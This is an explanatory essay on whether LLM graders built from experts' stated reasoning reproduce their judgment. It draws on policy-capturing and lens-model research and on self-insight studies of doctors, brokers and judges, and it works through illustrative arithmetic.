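# Do automated judges built from experts' stated reasoning reproduce the experts' judgment?

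## What it means for a grader to reproduce an expert's judgment

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI program behind chatbots, that scores or compares work in place of a human judge. Companies and researchers use LLM graders because experts are slow and expensive, and a chatbot can produce far more text than any panel of experts could read. To make a grader judge as an expert would, its builders usually ask experts how they judge and turn the answers into instructions.

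Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether experts accurately describe how they make judgments. Much of their evidence suggests that experts misdescribe how they weigh information, in which case a grader built from an expert's description would repeat its errors. Some researchers reply that experts know their own judgment better than the usual tests suggest. Researchers also found earlier that a simple formula imitating an expert can be more accurate than the expert, so a grader might instead correct the expert's mistakes. Before weighing these views, we need to define what it means for a grader to reproduce an expert's judgment.

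In a hypothetical case, a company hires a physician to rate a chatbot's answers to patients' questions on a scale from 1 to 10. After she has rated a few hundred, an engineer asks her how she decides. She replies that she mostly looks for what the answer leaves out. She also checks whether it tells the patient how soon to see a doctor, and she gives a little credit for length, because patients like a full explanation. The engineer pastes her reply into an LLM's prompt, and the LLM then rates a hundred thousand answers that no physician will read.

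Real projects follow the same process with more people and more steps. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Forum AI asked senior practitioners to assess the same chatbot outputs and explain their reasoning, condensed the transcripts into written standards, and built LLM graders to apply them to AI-written news. In medicine, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of LLM graders on HealthBench, a public collection of 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each conversation, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

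### Stated weights and captured weights

In psychology, a cue is any piece of information that a judge can use. The physician's explanation mentions three cues: completeness, advice on urgency, and length. Her policy is how she turns those cues into a rating, and the usual summary of it is a set of weights, one for each cue. Her stated weights are the ones she gives when asked. If the engineer asked her to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, she might give 60 to completeness, 30 to urgency, and 10 to length.

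We can infer another set of weights, her captured weights, from her ratings without asking her. If good advice on urgency raises her ratings twice as much as completeness does, her captured weights put urgency first, regardless of what she told the engineer. Her self-insight is how closely her stated weights match her captured weights.

Policy capturing, the method for finding captured weights, got its name at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas in the early 1960s. In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*, Joe Ward, a researcher at Lackland, recalled that the Air Force wanted to assign people to jobs so as to get the most value from them, but nobody could put a number on the value of a given person in a given job. Counsellors were making the assignments anyway, so Ward and his colleagues reasoned that the counsellors' decisions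 must reflect these values and that a regression could extract them.

In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) used the four-step method on 28 general practitioners in Ireland.

1. *Vary the cues.* The researchers invented a patient, James, a 45-year-old factory worker with chronic low back pain, and wrote 34 versions of him. His history stayed the same throughout. Five cues changed from version to version: mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain, each on a scale from 1 to 100.
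2. *Collect judgments.* Every doctor rated every version from 1 to 6, once for how severe the case was now and once for the risk of future disability.
3. *Fit a regression for each judge.* The regression looks for the weights that come closest to reproducing that doctor's ratings when one multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results.
4. *Read off the weights.* The researchers converted them into shares of 100. In judging severity, one doctor had a share of 90 on mobility, while another had 98 on current pain.

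The regressions fitted well, accounting for about 80% of the variation in severity ratings and 74% in disability ratings for the median doctor. But much depends on the first step. If James had slept badly in every version in which he was in severe pain, no regression could have separated the effects of pain and poor sleep on the doctor's ratings. The number of cases also matters, and Dwyer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least five per cue.

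Captured weights describe a doctor's behaviour, not what went through the doctor's mind, so the method also works on machines. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM graders compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and also pick an overall winner. It then estimated each grader's weights by fitting its choices of winner to its attribute judgments. Weights estimated separately on two halves of the data agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. An LLM therefore has a policy that can be measured in the same sense as a doctor's, and one can compare the two.

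### The lens model equation

Judging whether a policy is good is a separate task that requires knowing the outcome, which is the true state of affairs the judge is trying to predict. For the physician, the outcome could be a score for how safely patients acted after reading an answer.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the judge and the outcome. In the 1960s other researchers turned his picture into a pair of regressions on the same cues, one for the judgments and one for the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them like this:

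Judgment: Ys = βs,1X1 + … + βs,kXk + εs

Outcome: Ye = βe,1X1 + … + βe,kXk + εe

Each X is a cue, each β is a weight, and ε is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The letter s marks the judge's side and e the environment's. From these two regressions follows the lens model equation:

ra = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- **ra**, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
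- **Re**, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best prediction that a weighted sum of the cues can give.
- **Rs**, consistency, is how closely the judge's judgments follow her own fitted policy.
- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the outcome does.
- **C** is the correlation between the two unexplained parts. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something relevant that is not on the list of cues, or uses a listed cue in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

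In a numerical version of the physician example, her three cues vary independently and every variable is standardized. Her ratings yield weights of 0.8 for urgency, 0.4 for completeness and 0.1 for length. The outcomes yield weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The weight for length is negative because some patients stop reading a long answer before they reach the important part.

With independent cues the arithmetic is short. Consistency is the square root of 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.01, which is 0.9. Predictability is the square root of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04, which is 0.7. For G, multiply the paired weights, add them up and divide by the product of Re and Rs: (0.48 + 0.12 − 0.02) / 0.63 = 0.92. Let C be 0.1, since she sometimes spots a dangerous drug interaction that none of the three cues covers. Then

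ra = 0.92 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.44 = 0.58 + 0.03 = 0.61.

Most of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect 1 comes from Re, because even ideal weights could not predict patients' behaviour from these cues with a correlation above 0.7. Karelaia and Hogarth found similar values for real judges. Across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, average achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80 and C at 0.05.

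Because the equation uses correlations, it does not measure whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient across the board. A physician who gave every answer two points too few would have the same ra. The equation also has no term for what the judge believes about her own weights. The physician thinks completeness counts for twice as much as urgency, while her ratings show the reverse. Her mistaken belief does no harm as long as she does the rating herself, but it matters once a grader works from her words.

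### What a grader is made from

The physician answered the engineer with general rules, the most common raw material for a grader. Rubrics and codebooks (written sets of labels with instructions for applying them) are also general rules. The idea of building a grader from such rules is older than LLMs. Ward described a companion to policy capturing called policy specifying, in which the judge writes the formula herself, looks at the scores it produces, and adjusts it until she is satisfied. An LLM's instructions are usually looser than a formula. Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric lists criteria but leaves the grader to decide how much each one counts. An LLM given the physician's rules, for example, has to interpret the word "mostly".

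Builders can also collect rationales, the reasons an expert gives for one judgment on one case. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of material on tutoring transcripts. Some experts answered questions about the boundaries between labels without seeing the passages that had prompted the questions. Others labelled difficult passages and explained each label. An LLM then used the experts' answers and explanations to revise the codebook. Rationales stay close to the act of judging because the expert has the case in front of her. But they are still self-descriptions, and an expert can give a sensible reason for a verdict she reached in some other way. Many projects use both kinds of material. Goldfarb and colleagues, for example, collected reasons on concrete outputs because they did not want to rely on abstract principles alone, then condensed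 those reasons into general standards.

The remaining option is to have the expert say only which answers pass, and let a training procedure infer how to grade from those verdicts. The Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses one grader that works from written criteria and another trained on verdicts. The first, GPT-5.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, without any training on the physicians' decisions. The second is a much smaller model trained on 52,209 such decisions. Verdicts don't include the expert's description of how she weighs different considerations, so her mistakes about that can't directly affect the grader. However, this approach requires a great many verdicts, and a verdict doesn't show the reasons for it.

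Researchers can also give captured weights to an LLM as text. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted a regression to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They then told LLMs in plain words which features of a case had been strong, moderate or weak indicators of the court's rulings. These instructions came from the court's decisions rather than from its judges' explanations of them, although they read like general rules.

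### One expert, a panel, or the truth

Builders often report that a grader "matches experts", which can mean that it matches one expert's own judgments, the consensus of a panel, or the true outcome.

Most LLM graders are meant to match the judgment of a panel of experts. At Forum AI, two experts labelled each item and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Serious disagreements went to a larger group, which decided by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that such a consensus is not objective truth, and that an equally qualified panel might have reached a different one.

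A grader can agree with a panel overall and still fail to reproduce the judgment of one of its members. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 answers from the Thai bar examination to three trained examiners and 26 LLMs. On ten of the answers, all 29 scores were close together. On contested answers, one examiner interpreted the grading rules differently from the other two, and none of the 26 LLMs reproduced that examiner's interpretation. Anyone who chose among these LLMs by their agreement with the panel would have picked one that reproduced the majority's judgment well.

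A grader can agree with experts of either sort and still fail to predict outcomes. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes an early study by Einhorn in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgments and the patients' survival was −0.001, so a grader that reproduced those judgments perfectly would not have predicted survival either.

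Many judgments have no outcome to check them against. Dwyer and colleagues did not assess whether the Irish doctors were right about James, because there is no accepted standard for how much sleep or motivation should count. Researchers sometimes use another opinion instead. In one of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, the "outcome" for 13 physicians rating heart failure was the judgment of a single physician. A high score in such a study shows only that colleagues agree.

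### The expert's agreement with herself

A grader meant to reproduce one expert's judgment can't be required to agree with that expert every time, because experts are not perfectly consistent themselves. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences into categories, and each expert saw 62 identically worded sentences twice. They chose the same category both times in roughly 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the expert. A careful test of consistency gives the expert time to forget the first round of judgments. For *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, a researcher scored 20 chatbot responses again after four weeks, in a new random order.

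The lens model equation can be used to calculate this yardstick. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) applies it to two judges instead of a judge and an outcome. Leaving out the small C term, their agreement is roughly G × Rs1 × Rs2, where G is how closely their policies match and Rs1 and Rs2 are their consistencies. If the two judges are the physician in March and the physician in April, her policy has not changed, so G is 1 and her agreement with herself is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A grader that reaches 0.81 therefore predicts her ratings as well as she does. A grader that applied her exact policy with perfect consistency would agree with her at 0.9, the most that any copy of her policy could achieve.

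That calculation assumes that any variation in her ratings that her fitted policy doesn't explain is inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat 1 − Rs² as an estimate of a judge's inconsistency. But the physician also notices drug interactions, and if she does so reliably, her repeated ratings will agree at more than 0.81. That higher agreement would show that the three cues miss part of what she does. Only repeated cases can reveal this, since Rs can be low either because the judge is inconsistent or because she uses information that the researcher left out.

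An expert's agreement with colleagues is a poor standard for a grader built to copy that expert, because the grader could agree with the expert as well as a colleague does and still miss what is particular to the expert's judgment. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers assessed chatbot answers about nerve pain from the lower back. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each reviewer's agreement with their own repeated ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.0, and agreement between the two reviewers ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. These figures are rough because each chatbot answered only nine questions, but for five of the six chatbots, both reviewers agreed more with their own ratings than with each other's.

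Even large datasets need repeat judgments by the same expert. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in the physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. About 82% was residual variation, which mixes stable differences in how physicians react to particular cases with each physician's own inconsistency. A grader could in principle learn the stable differences but not the inconsistency.

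### Inheritance, correction and substitution

When the weights an expert states match those captured from her judgments, a grader that follows what she says also follows her practice. Three results are possible when the weights differ.

- **Inheritance:** the grader follows the stated weights, including the places where they misdescribe the expert's judgments.
- **Correction:** the grader comes closer to the captured weights, or to the weights that predict the outcome, than the expert's own description does.
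- **Substitution:** the grader follows neither and applies the policy that the LLM would have used anyway.

One can tell them apart by running policy capturing on the grader and comparing its weights with the others. Weller and Barkett use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The table shows this similarity for three imaginary graders, all built from the physician's explanation. Her stated weights were 30 for urgency, 60 for completeness and 10 for length.

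| Grader | Urgency | Completeness | Length | Similarity to stated weights | Similarity to captured weights | Similarity to outcome weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Correction | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Substitution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Even the inheriting grader has a similarity of 0.83 to the captured weights, because the physician's stated reasoning and her actual judgments both favour complete answers with good advice on urgency. A single high similarity therefore proves little, and we need to compare the similarities to see which is highest.

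It also helps to know how the LLM would have judged without the expert's input. Weller and Barkett ran ten LLMs on the court cases before telling them anything about the court's past policy. Their similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. The LLM at 0.84 already resembled the court, so a close match after it read the instructions would have been weak evidence that the instructions caused the match.

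Matching verdicts are not enough to show that a grader reproduces an expert's judgment, because the two may have different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues looked at chatbot answers that both a clinician and an LLM grader had judged incomplete, and found that the two fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of them. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the LLM wanted a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This comparison covers the reasons each side stated, not how much each consideration influenced the verdicts.

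It is sometimes better for a grader to inherit an expert's mistakes about his own reasoning. Weller and Barkett also studied a set of historical German credit decisions, in which applicants' sex and marital status carried about as much weight as their property or housing. If a loan officer at that bank sincerely but wrongly believed that an applicant's sex played no part in his decisions, a grader built from his stated reasoning would ignore sex. It would then treat applicants more fairly than a faithful copy of his judgments.

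## The case that graders inherit experts' errors about themselves

The imaginary loan officer misdescribed his own judgment in a way that happened to benefit applicants. People who expect graders to inherit experts' errors think that such misdescriptions are common and that most benefit nobody. A grader that follows such a description will judge the way the expert says she judges rather than the way she actually does.

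Better LLMs would not solve this problem, because they would also follow mistaken instructions more closely. Asking more experts helps only if their mistakes differ. If an engineer averages the reports of twenty physicians, random errors largely cancel out. But if most of the twenty overstate how much they care about completeness, the average will be too high. The view therefore depends on experts misreporting their weights by a lot and erring in the same direction.

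### Ten cues claimed, four detected

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, compared the prescribing decisions of 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, with the doctors' own descriptions of how they decide. Each doctor judged 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol who had already received advice on diet. For each patient, the doctor saw 13 cues on a computer screen and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers generated the cues at random, so that no two correlated above 0.20 and a regression could separate their effects.

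After the last patient, Clare Harries, one of the researchers, went through the list of cues with the doctor, so the doctors were describing judgments they had just made. She asked which way each cue had pushed the decision, if at all, and how much it had mattered, from 0 to 10.

The table shows how many doctors said a cue had influenced them, in either direction, and how many gave it a statistically significant weight in their ratings.

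| Cue | Doctors who said they used it (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed it (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Evidence of diseased arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Age | 26 | 10 |
| Body weight | 26 | 8 |
| Sex | 25 | 5 |
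| Compliance with advice on diet | 23 | 8 |
| Personality | 14 | 2 |
| Occupation | 10 | 3 |

On average, the doctors claimed to use about ten cues, and the regressions detected about four. For every cue, more doctors claimed to use it than detectably did. Some of this gap may come from the statistical test, which can miss a cue that a doctor used only slightly. But the test cannot explain why diabetes detectably influenced 22 doctors and family history only 7, when the doctors rated the two as equally important, with a median of 7 out of 10 for both.

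Doctors were usually right when they said a cue had made no difference, but less reliable when they said one had mattered. An engineer who showed experts a list of possible criteria could therefore trust their rejections more than their acceptances.

Suppose an engineer built a grader from the median stated ratings. Patient A has the highest cholesterol level in the set and no other risk factor. Patient B has the lowest level, but also has badly controlled blood pressure, diseased arteries and a parent with heart disease. Under the stated ratings, A gets 9 points for cholesterol and B gets 6 + 6 + 7 = 19 points for the three risk factors, so the grader would favour treating B. The doctors' average captured weights were 0.38 for cholesterol and 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21 for the three risk factors, which favours treating A. The grader would therefore not reproduce the doctors' judgment, though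 it might give better advice, since Evans and colleagues thought the doctors neglected risk factors they should have considered.

### A few strong cues and many weak ones

Psychologists had described the same pattern a quarter of a century earlier. In their 1971 review of research on judgment, *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how heavily they rely on a few major ones. For instance, a judge whose decisions reflect weights of 70, 20 and 10 might report 45, 30 and 25. The judge ranks the cues correctly but reports a combined weight of 55 for the two weaker ones instead of 30.

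Many of these studies asked for weights the way Hoffman (1960) described in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. Hoffman had judges divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compared the points with weights from a regression. Two of his judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. One judge's points agreed closely with the regression weights, but the other's differed clearly for three cues.

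The regression fitted the second judge better than the judge with good self-insight, with correlations between predicted and actual judgments of 0.95 and 0.83 respectively. The second judge's poor self-insight therefore can't be explained by the regression failing to capture that judge's policy. A person can follow a simple weighted sum almost perfectly without being able to say what the weights are.

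Hoffman did not present either of these two judges as an expert. He also discussed a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality test. In a long interview, D said that he looked for overall patterns and paid most attention to extreme scores. He also said that some scores mattered only in pairs, such as those for affiliation and for liking change, which counted only if both were very high or very low.

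Hoffman turned this account into a formula. He multiplied the paired scores together, stretched the scale so that extreme scores counted for more, and compared D's own weights for these terms with weights fitted to D's ratings. D had given both pairs too much weight. Even with the terms defined as D wanted, the fitted weights reproduced his ratings better than his own did. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores did slightly better still, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.88 for the formula.

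If an engineer had faithfully written D's account into a grader's instructions, the grader would have been more complicated than D's judgments required, and no more like him. Hoffman called it reckless to generalise from D, a single case for whom he had no estimate of the error in the weights.

### How large the errors are, and whether experience makes them worse

John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed the same literature and rejected Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion. They thought "serious discrepancies" was no longer a fair summary of the evidence, and perhaps never had been. In Hoffman's plots of individual judges, they saw fairly good agreement between stated and captured weights. Hoffman gave no measure of agreement, so readers could reasonably differ. But John and Edwards also noticed that the stated weights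 were somewhat more even than the captured ones. The two reviews disagree more about the size of the error than about its direction.

The figures that count most against experts' knowledge of their own judgment come from stockbrokers. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) asked brokers and students to judge stocks described by eight cues, then divide 100 points among the cues to show how much weight they had given each. According to John and Edwards, the correlation between the average stated weights and the average weights inferred from the judgments was 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic's explanation was that the students had recently learned how to evaluate a stock and were still aware of the steps, while the brokers had done it so often that it had become automatic.

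If that explanation holds generally, the people whose judgment is most worth copying are the least able to describe it. Companies that build graders tend to look for such people, as Forum AI did in recruiting senior practitioners. But the evidence is thin, and Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of a method because their sample and cases were limited.

John and Edwards saw a similar effect of experience in a 1971 study by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford, but the participants were job seekers judging jobs for themselves, not expert judges. The results also give little support to the idea that experience reduces self-insight. Stated weights predicted the judgments of experienced and inexperienced job seekers about equally well, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.67. A regression predicted the experienced group's judgments much better than the inexperienced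 group's, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.41. Experience may have made people's judgments more regular without making their self-descriptions any worse.

Even the students' 0.79 does not show that they avoided overrating minor cues. A correlation between two sets of weights depends on the relative spacing of the weights within each set, not on the size of the gaps between them. In an extreme example from John and Edwards, one set puts nearly all the weight on the first of two cues and the other divides it almost equally, yet the two sets correlate perfectly. A judge who flattened all her weights towards the average would score perfectly for self-insight while making the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described.

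The method of calculating captured weights can also exaggerate the error. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. John and Edwards report that the brokers' stated weights agreed closely with captured weights that measured how far each factor moved a rating. Captured weights that measured each factor's share of the variation in the ratings looked more extreme, because that calculation squares the effects. In the physician example, urgency had a weight of 0.8 and length 0.1. These are 62% and 8% of the total, but squaring the weights changes the shares to 79% and 1%. A physician who gave length 8 points out of 100 would then seem to have overrated it eightfold.

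This doubt applies to Hoffman's captured weights, because they are shares of variation, but not to the weights in the Plymouth study, because Evans and colleagues did not square them. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch can have causes other than poor self-insight, since either the regression or the question put to the judge may fail to recover the judge's policy.

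### Judges who were not experts, and different ways of asking

John and Edwards also describe several studies without identifying the judges as experts. These studies can show how people in general describe their judgments, but they are weaker evidence about physicians or brokers.

In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, people predicted the economic growth of poor countries from four cues. When they divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each mattered, they spread the points more evenly than their judgments warranted. They also said they used far more of the cues than regressions on their judgments detected. In a 1973 study by Permut, fourteen people ranked ten qualities of a good instructor and rated hypothetical instructors. The correlation between a person's stated ranking and the one inferred by regression from their ratings averaged 0.55, but ranged from −0.13 to 0.84.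 John and Edwards suspected that the qualities were too closely correlated for the regressions to separate their effects, which would make some people's self-insight look worse than it was.

In 1975, Cook and Stewart tested whether asking judges for their weights in different ways would produce more accurate weights. They compared seven methods, including Hoffman's, in which judges divide 100 points. The judges evaluated applicants for financial aid, described by three cues, and applicants for graduate school, described by seven. John and Edwards report that the methods differed little in how well the resulting weights predicted the judgments, although dividing 100 points did best on both tasks.

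Averaged over the methods, stated weights accounted for 74% of the variation in judgments of financial aid and 53% in judgments of graduate applicants. Regression weights accounted for 80% and 66%, and equal weights for 62% and 39%. Stated weights therefore achieved about two thirds of regression's improvement over equal weights in the financial aid task, which had three cues, and about half in the graduate applicant task, which had seven. Self-descriptions may get worse as the number of cues grows, which would be a problem for long rubrics. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

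A free description may work better than a set of ratings. *Simply criminal* describes a study of burglars judging whether a house was occupied. Most of them correctly named the cue that mattered most in models of their judgments, the presence of a vehicle. Their answers to an open question matched the cue use in those models better than their ratings of the cues did. Burglars have experience, but they are very different from clinicians and examiners. Still, the result fits the idea that people usually know their most important cue but are wrong about the less important ones.

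### Cues that an expert might never mention

The Plymouth doctors rated cues that a researcher had given them. An expert who explains her judgment freely can make the opposite mistake and leave out a cue she relies on.

Bail decisions show how this could happen. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, used two models to predict judges' bail decisions in two courts. One weighed the many considerations that due process requires. The other was a short series of questions about whether the prosecution, the previous bench or the police had already taken a restrictive position on bail. At the first yes, it predicted a restrictive decision and used no other information. The second model predicted the decisions better. Dhami described the judges as "passing the buck", and found that the earlier decisions they relied on were not significantly related to the characteristics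 of the case.

Dhami compared the judges' practice with the principles of due process, so the comparison does not measure how well they knew their own policies. But if judges explained their decisions by those principles, a grader given their explanations as instructions would be told to consider the offence and the defendant's circumstances, and would miss the judges' practice of following the prosecution.

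An engineer could not tell from the magistrates' confidence that anything was wrong. In an earlier survey by Dhami, more than 80 magistrates made bail decisions in 27 hypothetical cases and in duplicates of seven of those cases, with only the name changed. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reported that over two thirds of the magistrates treated at least one duplicate differently from the original, although they were highly confident in their decisions.

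Other courts may work differently. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared similar models on 639 traffic court files and could not reproduce Dhami's finding that the simpler model was better. Experts often rely on very few cues, but not always, so a builder cannot assume that a new group does.

### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such errors occur because people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgments. When people have to explain a judgment, they instead draw on a theory, usually one shared with others, about what would plausibly lead to such a judgment. They are sincere, and the answer feels to them like a memory of having reasoned that way.

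Their evidence came from lay people. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect. In other experiments, people who had only heard about the situation guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave. If participants had been observing their own thinking, they should have known more than the outsiders.

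Nisbett and Wilson's account allows some explanations to be right, because a person's theory about what caused her judgment is correct when the real cause is also the plausible one. So a fairly accurate self-description does not prove that an expert has special access to her own judgment, since a colleague who knows the field might have described it equally well.

The theory accounts for most of what Evans and colleagues found in the Plymouth doctors. The doctors had learned that family history and high blood pressure raise the risk of heart disease, so they assumed these facts had influenced them. Medical training gives little reason to consider a patient's personality, and most doctors correctly said they had ignored it. Doctors also learn largely the same medicine, which would explain why so many overstated the influence of the same cues. Evans and colleagues suggest that the knowledge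 didn't affect the doctors' decisions because weighing so many risk factors at once is too complex to do intuitively.

The theory also predicts that experts who write a rationale after reaching a verdict will mention respectable considerations, whether or not these affected the verdict. They should omit influences that nobody regards as a good reason, such as the order in which they read two answers. Experts with the same training should often write similar rationales even if their captured weights differ. A colleague who saw only the case and the verdict should be able to write a rationale much like the expert's own.

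The last prediction is the most troubling for people building graders, because an LLM has been trained on the same textbooks the expert read. If the LLM could have written her rationale without her, the rationale contains no information about how her judgment differs from the standard account.

Doctors' comments on smokers show how easily people can find reasons for either decision. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which is a reason to treat a smoker's cholesterol. Yet 19 of the doctors whom Evans and colleagues interviewed said smoking made them less likely to prescribe, while 11 said it made them more likely. Some of the 19 thought the danger from smoking would outweigh any benefit of the drug. Others wanted to withhold treatment until the patient quit, or saw no point in helping people who would not help themselves.

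In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) found the same split when 20 general practitioners thought aloud about six patients. They concluded that the doctors' remarks were compatible with a search for arguments, even though the doctors spoke before making a final decision, when they had less need to justify one. So a rationale that only mentions a patient's smoking doesn't show which way the smoking pushed the doctor, and even a rationale that gives the direction doesn't show how much the smoking counted.

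Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people do know some private facts about themselves, including what they were paying attention to. When a physician writes that a chatbot's answer failed to mention a drug interaction, she almost certainly noticed the omission. Her account of whether it lowered her rating, and by how much, is less reliable. Builders lose this distinction when they condense rationales into general standards, because they treat what an expert noticed as important.

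In DeLucia and colleagues' HealthBench tests, clinicians often gave different reasons from the LLM for the same verdict. Their rationales therefore contained something that the LLM had not supplied by itself, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. A more direct test would be to have a second physician write reasons for the first one's verdicts, build a grader from each physician's rationales, and compare how well the two graders predict the first physician's verdicts on new cases. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the grader built from the first physician's own rationales should do little or no better than the other.

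## The case that experts describe themselves better than the tests suggest

When an expert's stated weights disagree with those captured from her judgments, she may not know how she judges, or the researcher may have measured one set of weights badly or asked for an answer in a form she couldn't give. People who favor the second explanation accept that experts make mistakes about themselves, but argue that most tests exaggerate those mistakes. If they're right, a grader built from a better interview could follow an expert's practice quite closely.

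The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014) give the fullest version of the argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, which sets four conditions for a fair test of what people know about their own decisions. The question has to concern whatever drove the decision. It should come during the decision or straight after it, and the person should have the same information in front of her as when she decided. Her answer shouldn't depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look good. The engineer who questioned the physician broke at least two of these conditions, because he asked her only after she had rated a few hundred answers, and with none of them in front of her.

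### How a test can hide what an expert knows

Experts usually state their weights once, after the last case, whereas captured weights are estimated from their ratings of every case. Both contain error, which lowers the correlation between them even if the expert knows her policy perfectly. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a physician's stated weights this week and next week would correlate at 0.6, and weights captured from two separate batches of her ratings would correlate at 0.8, perfect self-insight would produce an expected correlation of √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69. That is well below 1, but noise of this size could not explain the 0.34 that Slovic and colleagues found among stockbrokers.

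Noise also affects how many cues a regression detects. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis studies*, criticised researchers for treating a cue as unused whenever its weight was not statistically significant. Rakow demonstrated the problem with a formula that used seven cues to estimate applicants' chances of a university place. He analysed its estimates as if a person had made them, and the regression detected only five cues. A person who truthfully claimed to use all seven would have seemed to lack self-insight. The same problem probably inflated the gap in the Plymouth study, although missing two cues in seven is a much smaller error than missing six in ten.

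Correlated cues cause a different problem. When two cues nearly always occur together, a few changed ratings can shift the regression weight from one to the other, so researchers often invent cases in which the cues are unrelated. Newell and Shanks describe how this remedy can make a doctor look ignorant of her own policy. In her clinic, high blood pressure and excess weight usually go together, so she checks whichever she notices first. If she keeps switching between them in the invented cases, the regression gives each a moderate weight. She says that both matter a great deal, which fairly describes what she does with real patients.

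A researcher can also change a judge's apparent policy by changing the cases or the statistic. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports a test in which 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Standardized weights and simple correlations between cues and ratings differed significantly between the patterns. Raw weights, which show how far the rating moves when a cue changes by one unit, did not, though a test with only 14 people could have missed some instability in them.

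Experts and researchers may also mean different things by "important". A physician who gives urgency 30 points might mean that urgency matters that much to patients, while researchers take the points as urgency's share of the variation in her ratings. The Plymouth researchers guarded against this by asking how much each cue had influenced the doctor's own decisions, but a doctor could still have rated how much each cue matters to patients.

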